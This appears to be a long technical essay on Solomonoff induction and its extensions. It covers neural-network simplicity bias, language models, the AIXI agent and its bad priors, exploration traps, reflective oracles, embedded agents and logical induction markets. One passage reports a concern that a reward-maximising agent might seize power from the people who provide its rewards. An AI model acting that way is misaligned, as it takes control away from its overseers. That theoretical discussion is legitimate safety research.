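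Sterkenburg argues that any computable forecasting method counts as an approximation to some Solomonoff prior. For any such method, one can build a universal machine that imitates it when the input begins with a 0 and runs the universal machine U when the input begins with a thousand 1s. An approximation that reads fewer than a thousand bits never reaches U, so it imitates only the chosen method. Even c†, which never learns, is an approximation in this sense. The claim that the field is approaching Solomonoff's prior is therefore compatible with any computable method researchers might have built.

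He thinks the practical advice is weak too. It does not specify which of the infinitely many priors to approach, or which of two rough approximations is better now. It amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

A defender can avoid the first of these objections by choosing the machine before looking at the method. How close a given forecaster comes to that machine's prior is then a meaningful question. But *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves that closeness on average guarantees little about any particular pattern.

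Suppose a forecaster imperfectly imitates a mixture of hypotheses. When the mixture generates the data, the imitation loses on average at most η (eta) more points than the mixture over the whole sequence. Averaged over all the hypotheses by weight, the imitation's total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η. For a single hypothesis with weight w, however, the extra error can be of the order of η/w.

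The proof of the second result changes the mixture's forecasts only after openings that the mixture considers very improbable. Suppose a pattern has a weight of 2^(−30), and the mixture gives its opening symbols about the same probability because almost nothing else begins that way. After this opening, the imitation gives both symbols a probability of 1/2 for the next N places. The resulting penalty is at most N × 2^(−30) points on average, so with η = 0.001 the imitation can do this for about a million places. Its total squared error on the pattern is then more than 500,000, while the mixture's is at most about 21.

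Changing the machine also weakens the average guarantee. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits, the limit on the extra error includes a term proportional to 4^c × η, and 4^c is about a trillion when c = 20. A forecaster very close to one machine's prior may therefore be far from another's.

### Neural networks and simple functions

A neural network is a program with many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts step by step until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Large networks can fit almost any set of examples in a vast number of ways, most of which give bad predictions for new cases. Researchers have asked whether trained networks predict new cases well because they favour simple patterns, much as Solomonoff's prior does.

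In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) reported the bias towards simple functions discussed earlier in connection with Occam's razor. They used functions that give a yes or a no for each of the 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew random network parameters a hundred million times and measured the complexity of each resulting function by compressing its list of 128 outputs.

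The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a function picked at random is almost certainly complex. But with random parameters, each extra bit also roughly halved the probability of any particular function, so simple and complex functions appeared about equally often.

This prior is structured like Carnap's c*. Each function is a state-description that settles 128 yes-or-no questions. The network gave nearly equal probability to each level of complexity, much as c* gave equal probability to each possible number of black marbles. Mingard and colleagues also tested a learner that gave every function the same weight, as c† does with state-descriptions. After 64 of the 128 answers, about 2 × 10^19 functions still fitted, and the learner's guesses about the other 64 were no better than chance.

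The researchers could also weaken the network's bias toward simple functions by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. They estimated that even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions, and the network made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both versions did badly on very complex targets. Weakening the bias also made networks worse at classifying handwritten digits and small photographs.

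When the researchers changed the bias, performance fell. This supports their claim that the bias helps networks learn simple patterns, and it is much better evidence than a resemblance between networks and compression. But what counts as simple depends on how the inputs are encoded. If we assigned the 128 input codes to the same cases in a scrambled order, most simple targets would become complex, and the network would probably learn them badly. Carnap's functions and Solomonoff's prior similarly depend on how the facts are described.

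### Networks trained on the output of random programs

A more direct approach is to train a network on data from a universal machine. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They then trained several kinds of network to predict the next symbol in the programs' outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long.

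The method has a sound basis. If someone draws hypotheses at random according to their weights and generates data from them, the mixture with the same weights gives the forecasts with the lowest average logarithmic loss. A network that learned perfectly from unlimited data would therefore reproduce the prior behind the data. If the researchers also raised the limits on program length, steps and output without bound, that prior would approach a Solomonoff prior.

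Larger networks made better forecasts, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Nobody could compare the networks with Solomonoff's prior, so the researchers calculated a rough upper limit on its loss from shortened versions of the programs that had produced the data. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, although they never saw the programs. The training also slightly improved accuracy on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

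A separate experiment used sources in which the chance of each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. A computable method is known to be optimal for these sources, and the largest transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, matched it. This shows that a network can learn to forecast like a Bayesian mixture. But the transformers were trained on sequences of 256 symbols and failed on sequences of 1,024, where LSTMs, an older kind of network, did better. The transformers therefore lacked the property that makes Solomonoff's prior special, a guarantee that covers endless sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee universality.

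### Language models

Language models are trained on a large body of human writing to predict the next fragment of text. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, argue that such training implicitly compresses the data and approximates Bayesian inference. Wan and Mei (2025) connect language models to Solomonoff induction in the title of their paper, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, and note that computable functions can approximate Solomonoff's prior ever more closely. This is true of the prior, but language models produce forecasts, and no program can guarantee that its next estimate of Solomonoff's forecasts will be closer than its last. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues against the connection.

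Good compression can't settle this dispute, because any forecaster with a low logarithmic loss compresses its data well, whether or not it gives more weight to shorter programs. A model could compress English text well because it has learned how English works, which would not make it good at predicting the output of arbitrary programs.

The ideal can still be a source of ideas. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a neural network for visual puzzles that its designers built to approximate the best possible compression. Even Sterkenburg, who doubts that Solomonoff's theory can explain why neural networks work, accepts that it may inspire researchers.

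The theorems about mixtures are more useful here than the claim of universality. They suggest treating the training data as the source of a language model's prior, with common kinds of text getting large weights and rare kinds small ones. Li and Teng's result helps explain how a model can have excellent average scores and still do badly on an unusual task. It also suggests giving rare tasks a larger share of the training data, though developers have to decide which tasks deserve it. If they devote a tenth of the data to a rare family of tasks, the limit on the average extra error for that family depends on that tenth and on how well the model has learned, no matter how rare the tasks were before.

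## AIXI, an agent that acts on Solomonoff's prior

In Solomonoff induction, predictions have no effect on the sequence being predicted. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the theory to an agent he named AIXI, whose actions help determine what it observes next.

At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. In chess, for example, the action could be a move, the observation the opponent's reply, and the reward 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing each action in the light of everything that has happened so far. An environment ν gives the probability of each series of percepts for each series of actions. AIXI uses a mixture of environments,

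ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = the sum of w(ν) × ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) over all environments ν,

where the double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which the agent chooses. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The weights w(ν) are all positive, and Hutter usually set them at 2^(−K(ν)), so they depend on a universal machine just as they did for Solomonoff.

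If the last step is m, AIXI's next action is

a_t = argmax(a_t) Σ(e_t) max(a_(t+1)) Σ(e_(t+1)) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_t + … + r_m] × ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The mixture ξ gives the probability of a complete series of percepts, and the square brackets contain the reward still to come in that series. Each Σ sums over the percepts that might arrive at one step, and each "max" picks the best action for that step, given everything observed by then. "Argmax" gives the first action of the best plan. If there is no last step, Hutter gives later rewards smaller and smaller weights to keep the total finite.

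Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.5. With probability 0.3, the right one gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and otherwise it never gives any reward.

| Pulls remaining | Expected total from always pulling left | Expected total from trying right first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 |

The right lever is a bad bet for a single pull, but one try shows which lever is better for all later pulls. The formula therefore makes the agent try the right lever if at least three pulls remain. The agent needs no separate instruction to explore, because the expected reward already includes the value of information.

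In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though more a definition than an algorithm. He argued that it could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent could. He had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. By definition, AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all environments with the weights w(ν).

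### A prior that stops the agent from exploring

In pure forecasting, changing the universal machine lowers the total score by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. For almost any computable policy, there is a universal machine that makes AIXI follow it.

Their construction starts with an ordinary mixture ξ and a chosen policy, such as "always pull the left lever". They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of zero for ever, which they call "hell". They then form a new mixture,

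ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε (epsilon) is a small positive number. This still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is as legitimate a universal mixture as ξ. They call the prior behind it dogmatic.

With ε = 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 that the agent is in ν, so ν has a probability of 100/101 and ξ has 1/101. For simplicity, suppose ξ contains only the two possibilities for the right lever, and compare average rewards per pull over a very long future. If the agent pulls left, it expects 0.5 per pull under both ν and ξ. If it tries the right lever, it expects nothing under ν and an average of 0.65 under ξ, so its overall expected reward is 0.65/101, or about 0.006 per pull.

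| Left lever pays | Expected average from trying right | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0064 | Left |
| 0.02 | 0.0031 | Left |
| 0.001 | 0.0030 | Right |

The agent stays with the left lever even when it pays only 0.02 and the right one would pay 1. Leike and Hutter proved in general that, with a prior of this kind, the chosen policy's action is the only optimal one as long as the policy's expected reward under ξ stays above ε.

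A million pulls of the left lever do not change the odds, because ν and ξ give every result of those pulls the same probability. Only a pull of the right lever could distinguish the two hypotheses, and the agent never makes one. The forecaster with the rigged machine U′ was better off, because the next symbol arrived whatever it forecast, and one bad forecast was enough to correct the mistake.

The rigging can also be much smaller than in that example. On the machine behind the dogmatic prior, an interpreter for the original machine takes only about seven bits when ε is 0.01. A pure forecaster would lose seven or eight points in total from a difference of that size, but the agent can lose half of its possible reward at every step forever.

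Solomonoff's convergence theorem still holds in a limited form, since AIXI's estimate of the rewards from its own policy approaches the true value. An agent that keeps pulling the left lever comes to predict that lever's rewards correctly. But the policy itself can still be poor. Leike and Hutter point out that when the task is to predict bits for a reward of 1 per correct guess, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The prior loses this hold only if the agent cares about nothing beyond the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

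Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference prior" for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The universal machine that defines this prior first reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the meaning of the agent's m actions. Every action then has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how its designer breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter say that such machines should count as unnatural, but they could not find a test that excludes them. One candidate test requires that a new machine and some reference machine each have a short interpreter for the other. The dogmatic machine may well pass if the policy is simple, since an interpreter for it needs little more than a description of the policy and of ε. The test also doesn't specify which machine should be the reference.

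A subjective Bayesian can reply that the agent is behaving sensibly, since someone 99 per cent sure that the right lever led to permanent ruin should leave it alone. A contributor to *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that an agent with a good prior will explore as much as it should without being forced to. This is correct, but accepting it means giving up the claim that AIXI is the best agent whatever machine its designer chooses, because the designer has to supply the good prior and experience may never correct a bad one.

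### Pareto optimality and the intelligence measure

Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Hutter's proof that AIXI has this property does not distinguish it from any other agent. Suppose that some policy does at least as well as the policy of doing nothing in every environment, and better in at least one. At some point it must act where the other does nothing. Some computable environment leads both policies to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing there and 0 forever if it acts. The policy that acts does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

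The other optimality claim concerns average performance. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence in this way. If V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

Υ(π) = the sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν) over all environments ν.

AIXI gets the highest possible score if the agent and the test use the same universal machine. If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior instead, its score on the original test can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. AIXI can also score badly if it stays fixed and the test changes. For example, the test could give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the agent gets reward 0 forever if its first action is the one AIXI takes, and reward 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI would then score less than 0.001, and any policy with a different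 first action would score more than 0.999. If the test uses yet another universal machine, doing nothing counts as almost the most intelligent policy.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence and names uncomputability as the main difficulty. It also suggests that the score is continuous and can improve with more computing power and data. The choice of machine seems the more serious problem for a measure of intelligence, because changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. On the machine in the last example, no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999, so improvement there could not be gradual.

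### Exploration and irreversible mistakes

Laurent Orseau had already proved in 2010, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, that AIXI can be suboptimal. He traced the problem to the fact that AIXI acts as well as predicts. Researchers have since looked for asymptotically optimal agents, meaning agents that in every computable environment eventually do almost as well as the best policy could from the same position. This standard does not depend on the choice of universal machine.

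Making the agent explore before it starts to maximise reward is not enough to solve the problem. After a learning period of 1,000 steps, a prior can still give most of its weight to an environment in which a deviation leads to hell only from step 1,001 onwards. Occasional random actions are not enough either. If their probability falls as 1/t, for example, the agent may never notice something that can be observed only at very rare moments.

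A better remedy is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current probabilities. It follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the reward it cares about, then picks again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero.

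In the lever example, the agent with the dogmatic prior would pick the hypothesis "the right lever always pays 1" with probability 0.3/101, or about once in 337 periods. Until then it pulls the left lever and learns nothing about the right one, so the probability stays the same. Eventually it tries the right lever, and if that lever pays 1, the agent discovers this despite its prior.

However, the agent also tries the right lever if hell is real, and then it receives nothing forever. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, since no policy could do better from that point. The 2016 paper concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure inside.

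Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this observation into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that meet a strong version of the standard, in which the gap goes to zero with probability 1, and assume that the environment offers no way to get almost maximal rewards for ever. Any given event is then certain either to happen or to become inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again gets a recognisable chance to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

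In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed the strong standard as impossible to meet, but the proof they relied on covered only agents that never act at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent, Inq, that meets the standard by exploring more when it expects to learn more. The proof for Inq requires that the agent look only a bounded distance ahead. Whether more far-sighted agents can meet the standard remains an open question.

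Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the danger by assuming that an agent can get back to any situation from any other. Thompson sampling's average reward per step approaches that of the best policy under a related assumption, that an agent can recover most of the value it has lost through mistakes. Exploration can still lose a lot of reward. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.999, and one of a thousand others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and then needs about 500,000 more pulls to make up for the reward it lost.

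Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who takes over when the agent expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor to take over. This is a sensible compromise when exploration can be dangerous, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy, and the mentor must already know which actions are safe.

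### AIXI outside its own hypotheses

AIXI's second inherited problem is uncomputability. Its mixture contains only environments that a program can at least approximate from below. AIXI chooses its actions by comparing the consequences that the mixture forecasts, and no known program can approximate those actions from below. A world that contains AIXI, or another agent like it, is therefore not among the hypotheses AIXI considers, and the convergence theorem does not apply there. At best, researchers have shown that a program's estimates can settle on a policy whose value is within any chosen distance of AIXI's.

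*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A real machine, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on, and its computations obey the same physical laws as everything else.

The problem is clearest when several agents have to predict one another. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Like Putnam's string-building machine, the second player can win every time if the first player's forecasts are computable. If each player needs more computing power than any of its own hypotheses does, neither has a correct hypothesis about the other.

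Game theorists say that a prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the other players' actual policies a positive probability. Some small classes of policies make this possible because they contain a best response to any beliefs about the policies in the class. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each considers only policies that cooperate up to some step, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is also in the class. But if the players also consider "copy the other player's last move", the best response may fall outside the class. For more than twenty years after Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the problem in 1993, nobody found a large class with this property.

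### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found one using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A machine that can toss coins may ask the oracle whether some machine T, given input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. T may use the oracle too. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

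A machine can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the machine would then always output 1. The oracle can be consistent only by answering yes half of the time. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

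The construction escapes Putnam's argument because the string-builder can no longer determine whether a forecast of 1/2 is slightly high or slightly low. Its attempt to defeat the forecaster therefore produces a series of fair coin tosses, for which 1/2 is the right forecast.

Leike and colleagues proved that machines with a reflective oracle can carry out every computable policy, as well as a best policy for each suitable prior over the environments those machines can compute. An AIXI-like agent can therefore consider environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. Reflective oracles are uncomputable, but at least one is limit-computable. A program can build it up by choosing provisional answers to more and more questions and revising them whenever they turn out to be inconsistent, and each answer eventually stops changing.

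The construction does not remove the bad priors. In matching pennies, the first agent wins if the pennies match and the second wins if they differ. If one dogmatic agent repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, the first wins two thirds of the time. Either could win every time by changing policy, the first by always playing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads. But both keep their policies forever, because each assigns a high probability to disaster if it deviates. If they use Thompson sampling instead, they approach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing policy alone.

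Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Ordinary Bayesian agents of this kind converge to an approximate equilibrium without added exploration if they know which repeated game they are playing.

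The solution lets agents predict each other correctly, but all the machines must use the same oracle, chosen before the agents meet. More than one oracle is possible, and different oracles can give different answers about machines that sometimes fail to produce any output.

### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to use a single Solomonoff prior for the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent "joint AIXI" and tested it on one of the simplest possible environments, in which the reward always equals the action, either 0 or 1. They showed that for some uncomputable series of actions, the prior never reliably learns this rule.

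The failure comes from the missing probability in Solomonoff's prior. If the forecasts are scaled up at each step so that they add up to 1, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether this extends to environments governed by chance is an open question. The negative result is also limited because an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to the problem, though it still assumes unlimited computation and so may not explain how an agent should improve its own program.

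*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with a prior over whole universes, each of which includes the agent. An agent's own action is then evidence about what similar agents will do.

This affects decisions in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating has an expected reward of 3p and defecting has 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, and for an exact copy p is 1. Standard game theory recommends defection even against a copy, because neither choice causes the other. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

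They also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, since one short program can describe several similar agents. This gives a principled reason for the connection but not for its strength. Whether p is above or below 5/7 depends on program lengths, which depend on the choice of universal machine.

### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

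The probabilities in AIXI's mixture, like those in Solomonoff's prior, may add up to less than 1. This is mostly a technical inconvenience for forecasting, but an agent must assign a value to the missing probability. Researchers have usually treated it as the chance that the agent dies and receives no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death. They suggest treating it instead as ignorance about what happens next.

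One of their examples has a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, the environment has a 1/2 probability of producing nothing more. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, and so on. If the agent dies when the environment stops producing anything, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

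If silence means ignorance, the agent considers every way of filling in the missing future. Wyeth and Hutter examine a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst of these. The lowest possible reward in this example is 1, so the agent assumes a reward of 1 at every step after silence begins. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent should prefer it. The two readings therefore lead to opposite actions in the same environment with the same probabilities.

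They agree whenever 0 is the lowest possible reward, because a future of zeros is worth as much as death. So nobody using the standard definition of AIXI, with rewards from 0 to 1, had to choose between them. The agent's behavior can also depend on where the reward scale starts. If all rewards are negative, an agent that equates silence with death will seek silence, because death is worth 0.

Under suitable conditions, the ignorance reading also makes an agent's expected value easier to compute, since a program can approximate it from below. The reading works for goals other than rewards, which Wyeth and Hutter think could matter for AI safety, because an agent that maximises rewards might seize power from the people who provide them. But they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Scaling the probabilities up so that they sum to 1 also needs a justification,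 which they leave to future work.

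## Logical induction, a computable method for beliefs about mathematics

When Einstein calculated in 1915 that his equations implied the known shift in Mercury's orbit, he learned something without making a new observation. Carnap's theory can't represent this kind of learning. In his system, evidence e supports hypothesis h to degree 1 whenever e implies h, whether or not anyone has noticed. Anyone whose degrees of belief follow c therefore knows every logical consequence of the evidence. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues found it in almost all formal theories of intelligence (*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, 2016).

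The axioms of probability themselves require logical omniscience. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A mathematical truth follows from any statement, so this one follows from 1 + 1 = 2 and must be at least as probable. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 but has not worked out the digit, and sensibly gives 7 a probability of 1/10, violates the axioms.

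Ramsey and de Finetti had defended the axioms by arguing that anyone who violates them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can win money from anyone who has not, and it seems harsh to call the loser irrational. I. J. Good noticed this problem in 1950. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker standard that people with limited time could meet.

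### Probabilities on sentences after Carnap

In 1964 Haim Gaifman set out the conditions that make probabilities on the sentences of a rich language coherent. Theorems get probability 1 and contradictions 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. He also proposed that the probability of a general statement should be the limit of the probabilities that longer and longer lists of its instances are all true.

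In arithmetic this last condition is far too strong, because a reasoner that met it would know every truth, even those that nobody can prove. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves that only one coherent function satisfies the condition, the one that gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. Calculation settles a sum such as 2 + 2 = 4, so its probability is already 0 or 1. The probability of a general statement is the limit of the probability that its first n instances all hold, which is 1 if every instance holds and 0 if one fails. The same reasoning extends to sentences with more layers of "all" and "some".

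Without Gaifman's condition, some coherent functions are limit-computable. A program can go through all sentences in order and accept each one unless those it has already accepted refute it. It revises its choices when it finds a refutation, but each choice eventually stops changing. The paper averages several such functions to get probabilities between 0 and 1. No program can compute a coherent function outright. If one could, another program could answer every question of arithmetic in turn, always picking an answer that kept the joint probability of its answers above zero. The answers would be complete and consistent, and Gödel proved that no program can produce such a set.

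Solomonoff's prior does not solve the problem, because it treats an encoded sentence as a string of meaningless bits. Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) explains that conditioning this prior on a sentence leaves some probability on the sentence's negation. Demski's own prior draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and accepts each if it is consistent with those already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that this process accepts it, which a program can approximate.

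In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter and three colleagues studied functions that satisfy Gaifman's condition and give positive probability to sentences that could be true, so that instances can confirm a law. Demski and Will Sawin proved in 2013 that no program can approximate the distribution Hutter and his colleagues proposed, even in the limit.

Both priors also fail a simple statistical test that the mathematician Jeremy Hahn described. If 90 per cent of a long list of statements are true, any one of them should have a probability of about 0.9 unless logic requires a different value. All of Carnap's symmetrical functions pass because they treat individuals alike. Demski's prior may give about 0.5, because the random process is about as likely to draw a short statement as its negation.

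### A market in sentences

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley described a reasoner who revises probabilities every day. Instead of defining the right probabilities directly, they required that nobody with limited computing time be able to make unlimited money from the reasoner's mistakes.

In logical induction, a program called a deductive process adds proved sentences to a list each day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Every sentence has a daily price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.75 represents a degree of belief of 0.75.

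The traders are programs. On day n, each trader produces a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at any possible prices that day. It must produce the rule in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The amounts must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the amount traded.

Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so a trader's shares in them may never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world makes each sentence true or false in a way that is consistent with the proofs so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

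In an example from their paper, neither φ nor ψ has a proof, but "φ or ψ" has one that the process has not yet reached. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all.

| φ | ψ | Value of the shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $20 | +$15 |
| True | False | $10 | +$5 |
| False | True | $10 | +$5 |
| False | False | $0 | −$5 |

At first all four rows are plausible, and the trader could lose $5. Once the process proves "φ or ψ", the last row drops out and the trader has gained at least $5 in every plausible world. The trade doesn't require knowing which sentence is true or what either one means. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat it forever.

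A trader exploits the market if its gains in plausible worlds have no upper limit over time while its losses never exceed some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. This is the Dutch book standard with a limit on the bookmaker's computing time. Someone who spends a year calculating a digit of π may still win a bet against a logical inductor, but no efficient strategy can win an unlimited amount from such bets while risking only a fixed sum.

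### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can run such a market. The program first lists the traders by pairing every machine with every polynomial time limit, and it cancels a machine's trade if the machine exceeds its limit. It therefore doesn't need to determine which machines always finish in polynomial time, which no general procedure can do. Every efficiently computable trader appears on the list, whereas no program can list all computable patterns.

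The program then gives each trader a budget. For a budget of $5, it scales down any trade that could bring the trader's total loss above $5 in some plausible world. The amount a successful strategy needs to risk isn't known in advance, so the program includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b.

Next it combines these copies into one trader. The copy of the kth trader with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b) and starts trading on day k. With these weights, the combined losses never exceed $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combination could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain eventually exceeds a loss of $2. The argument resembles the one for Solomonoff's mixture, which never predicts much worse than any of its hypotheses.

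It remains to find prices at which the large trader can't win. Suppose the market has one sentence and two traders. Anna's program buys 0.8 − p shares at price p, and Ben's buys 0.4 − p, where a negative number means selling. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, their combined order is

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.4 − p) = 0.5 − 0.75p.

At a price of 2/3 the order is zero, because Anna's program buys exactly as many shares as Ben's sells. This price is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.4.

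With many sentences, the orders for one may depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that adds the number of shares ordered for each sentence to its price, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. Since the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the large trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit, whichever sentences are true.

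The exact prices may have endless decimal expansions, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the large trader's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The gains over all days add up to less than $1, so the large trader does not exploit the market. Therefore, none of the traders inside it does either.

### What the prices learn

Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. So every price converges. If the price of a provable sentence settled at 0.9, a trader could buy a share every day after its proof appeared and gain 10 cents a day. Similar trades force the limiting prices to satisfy all of Gaifman's requirements for coherence, though not his condition on general statements.

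These results describe the end of an infinite process, but others describe the price of the nth sentence on day n. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and the program takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. The nth sentence is "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". The only way to prove it may be to run the program, which could take until long after day n. Even so, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences cheaply, waiting for each proof before buying the next.

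The prices also come to reflect logical relations between open questions. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to nearly 1 on day n, even when the market has no information about which is true. If no efficient method can predict certain digits far into π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 before anyone has time to calculate the digit. Carnap's functions could learn frequencies of this kind for marbles, but they gave every statement about π a probability of 0 or 1 from the start.

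Reasonable prices can still look badly calibrated. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group is tied to a different late digit of π. If the digit is even, every sentence in the group is true, and if it is odd, every sentence is false. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence, but partway through a large group, most of the sentences so far may be true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 0.8 either settles near 0.8 or never settles but keeps returning to about 0.8.

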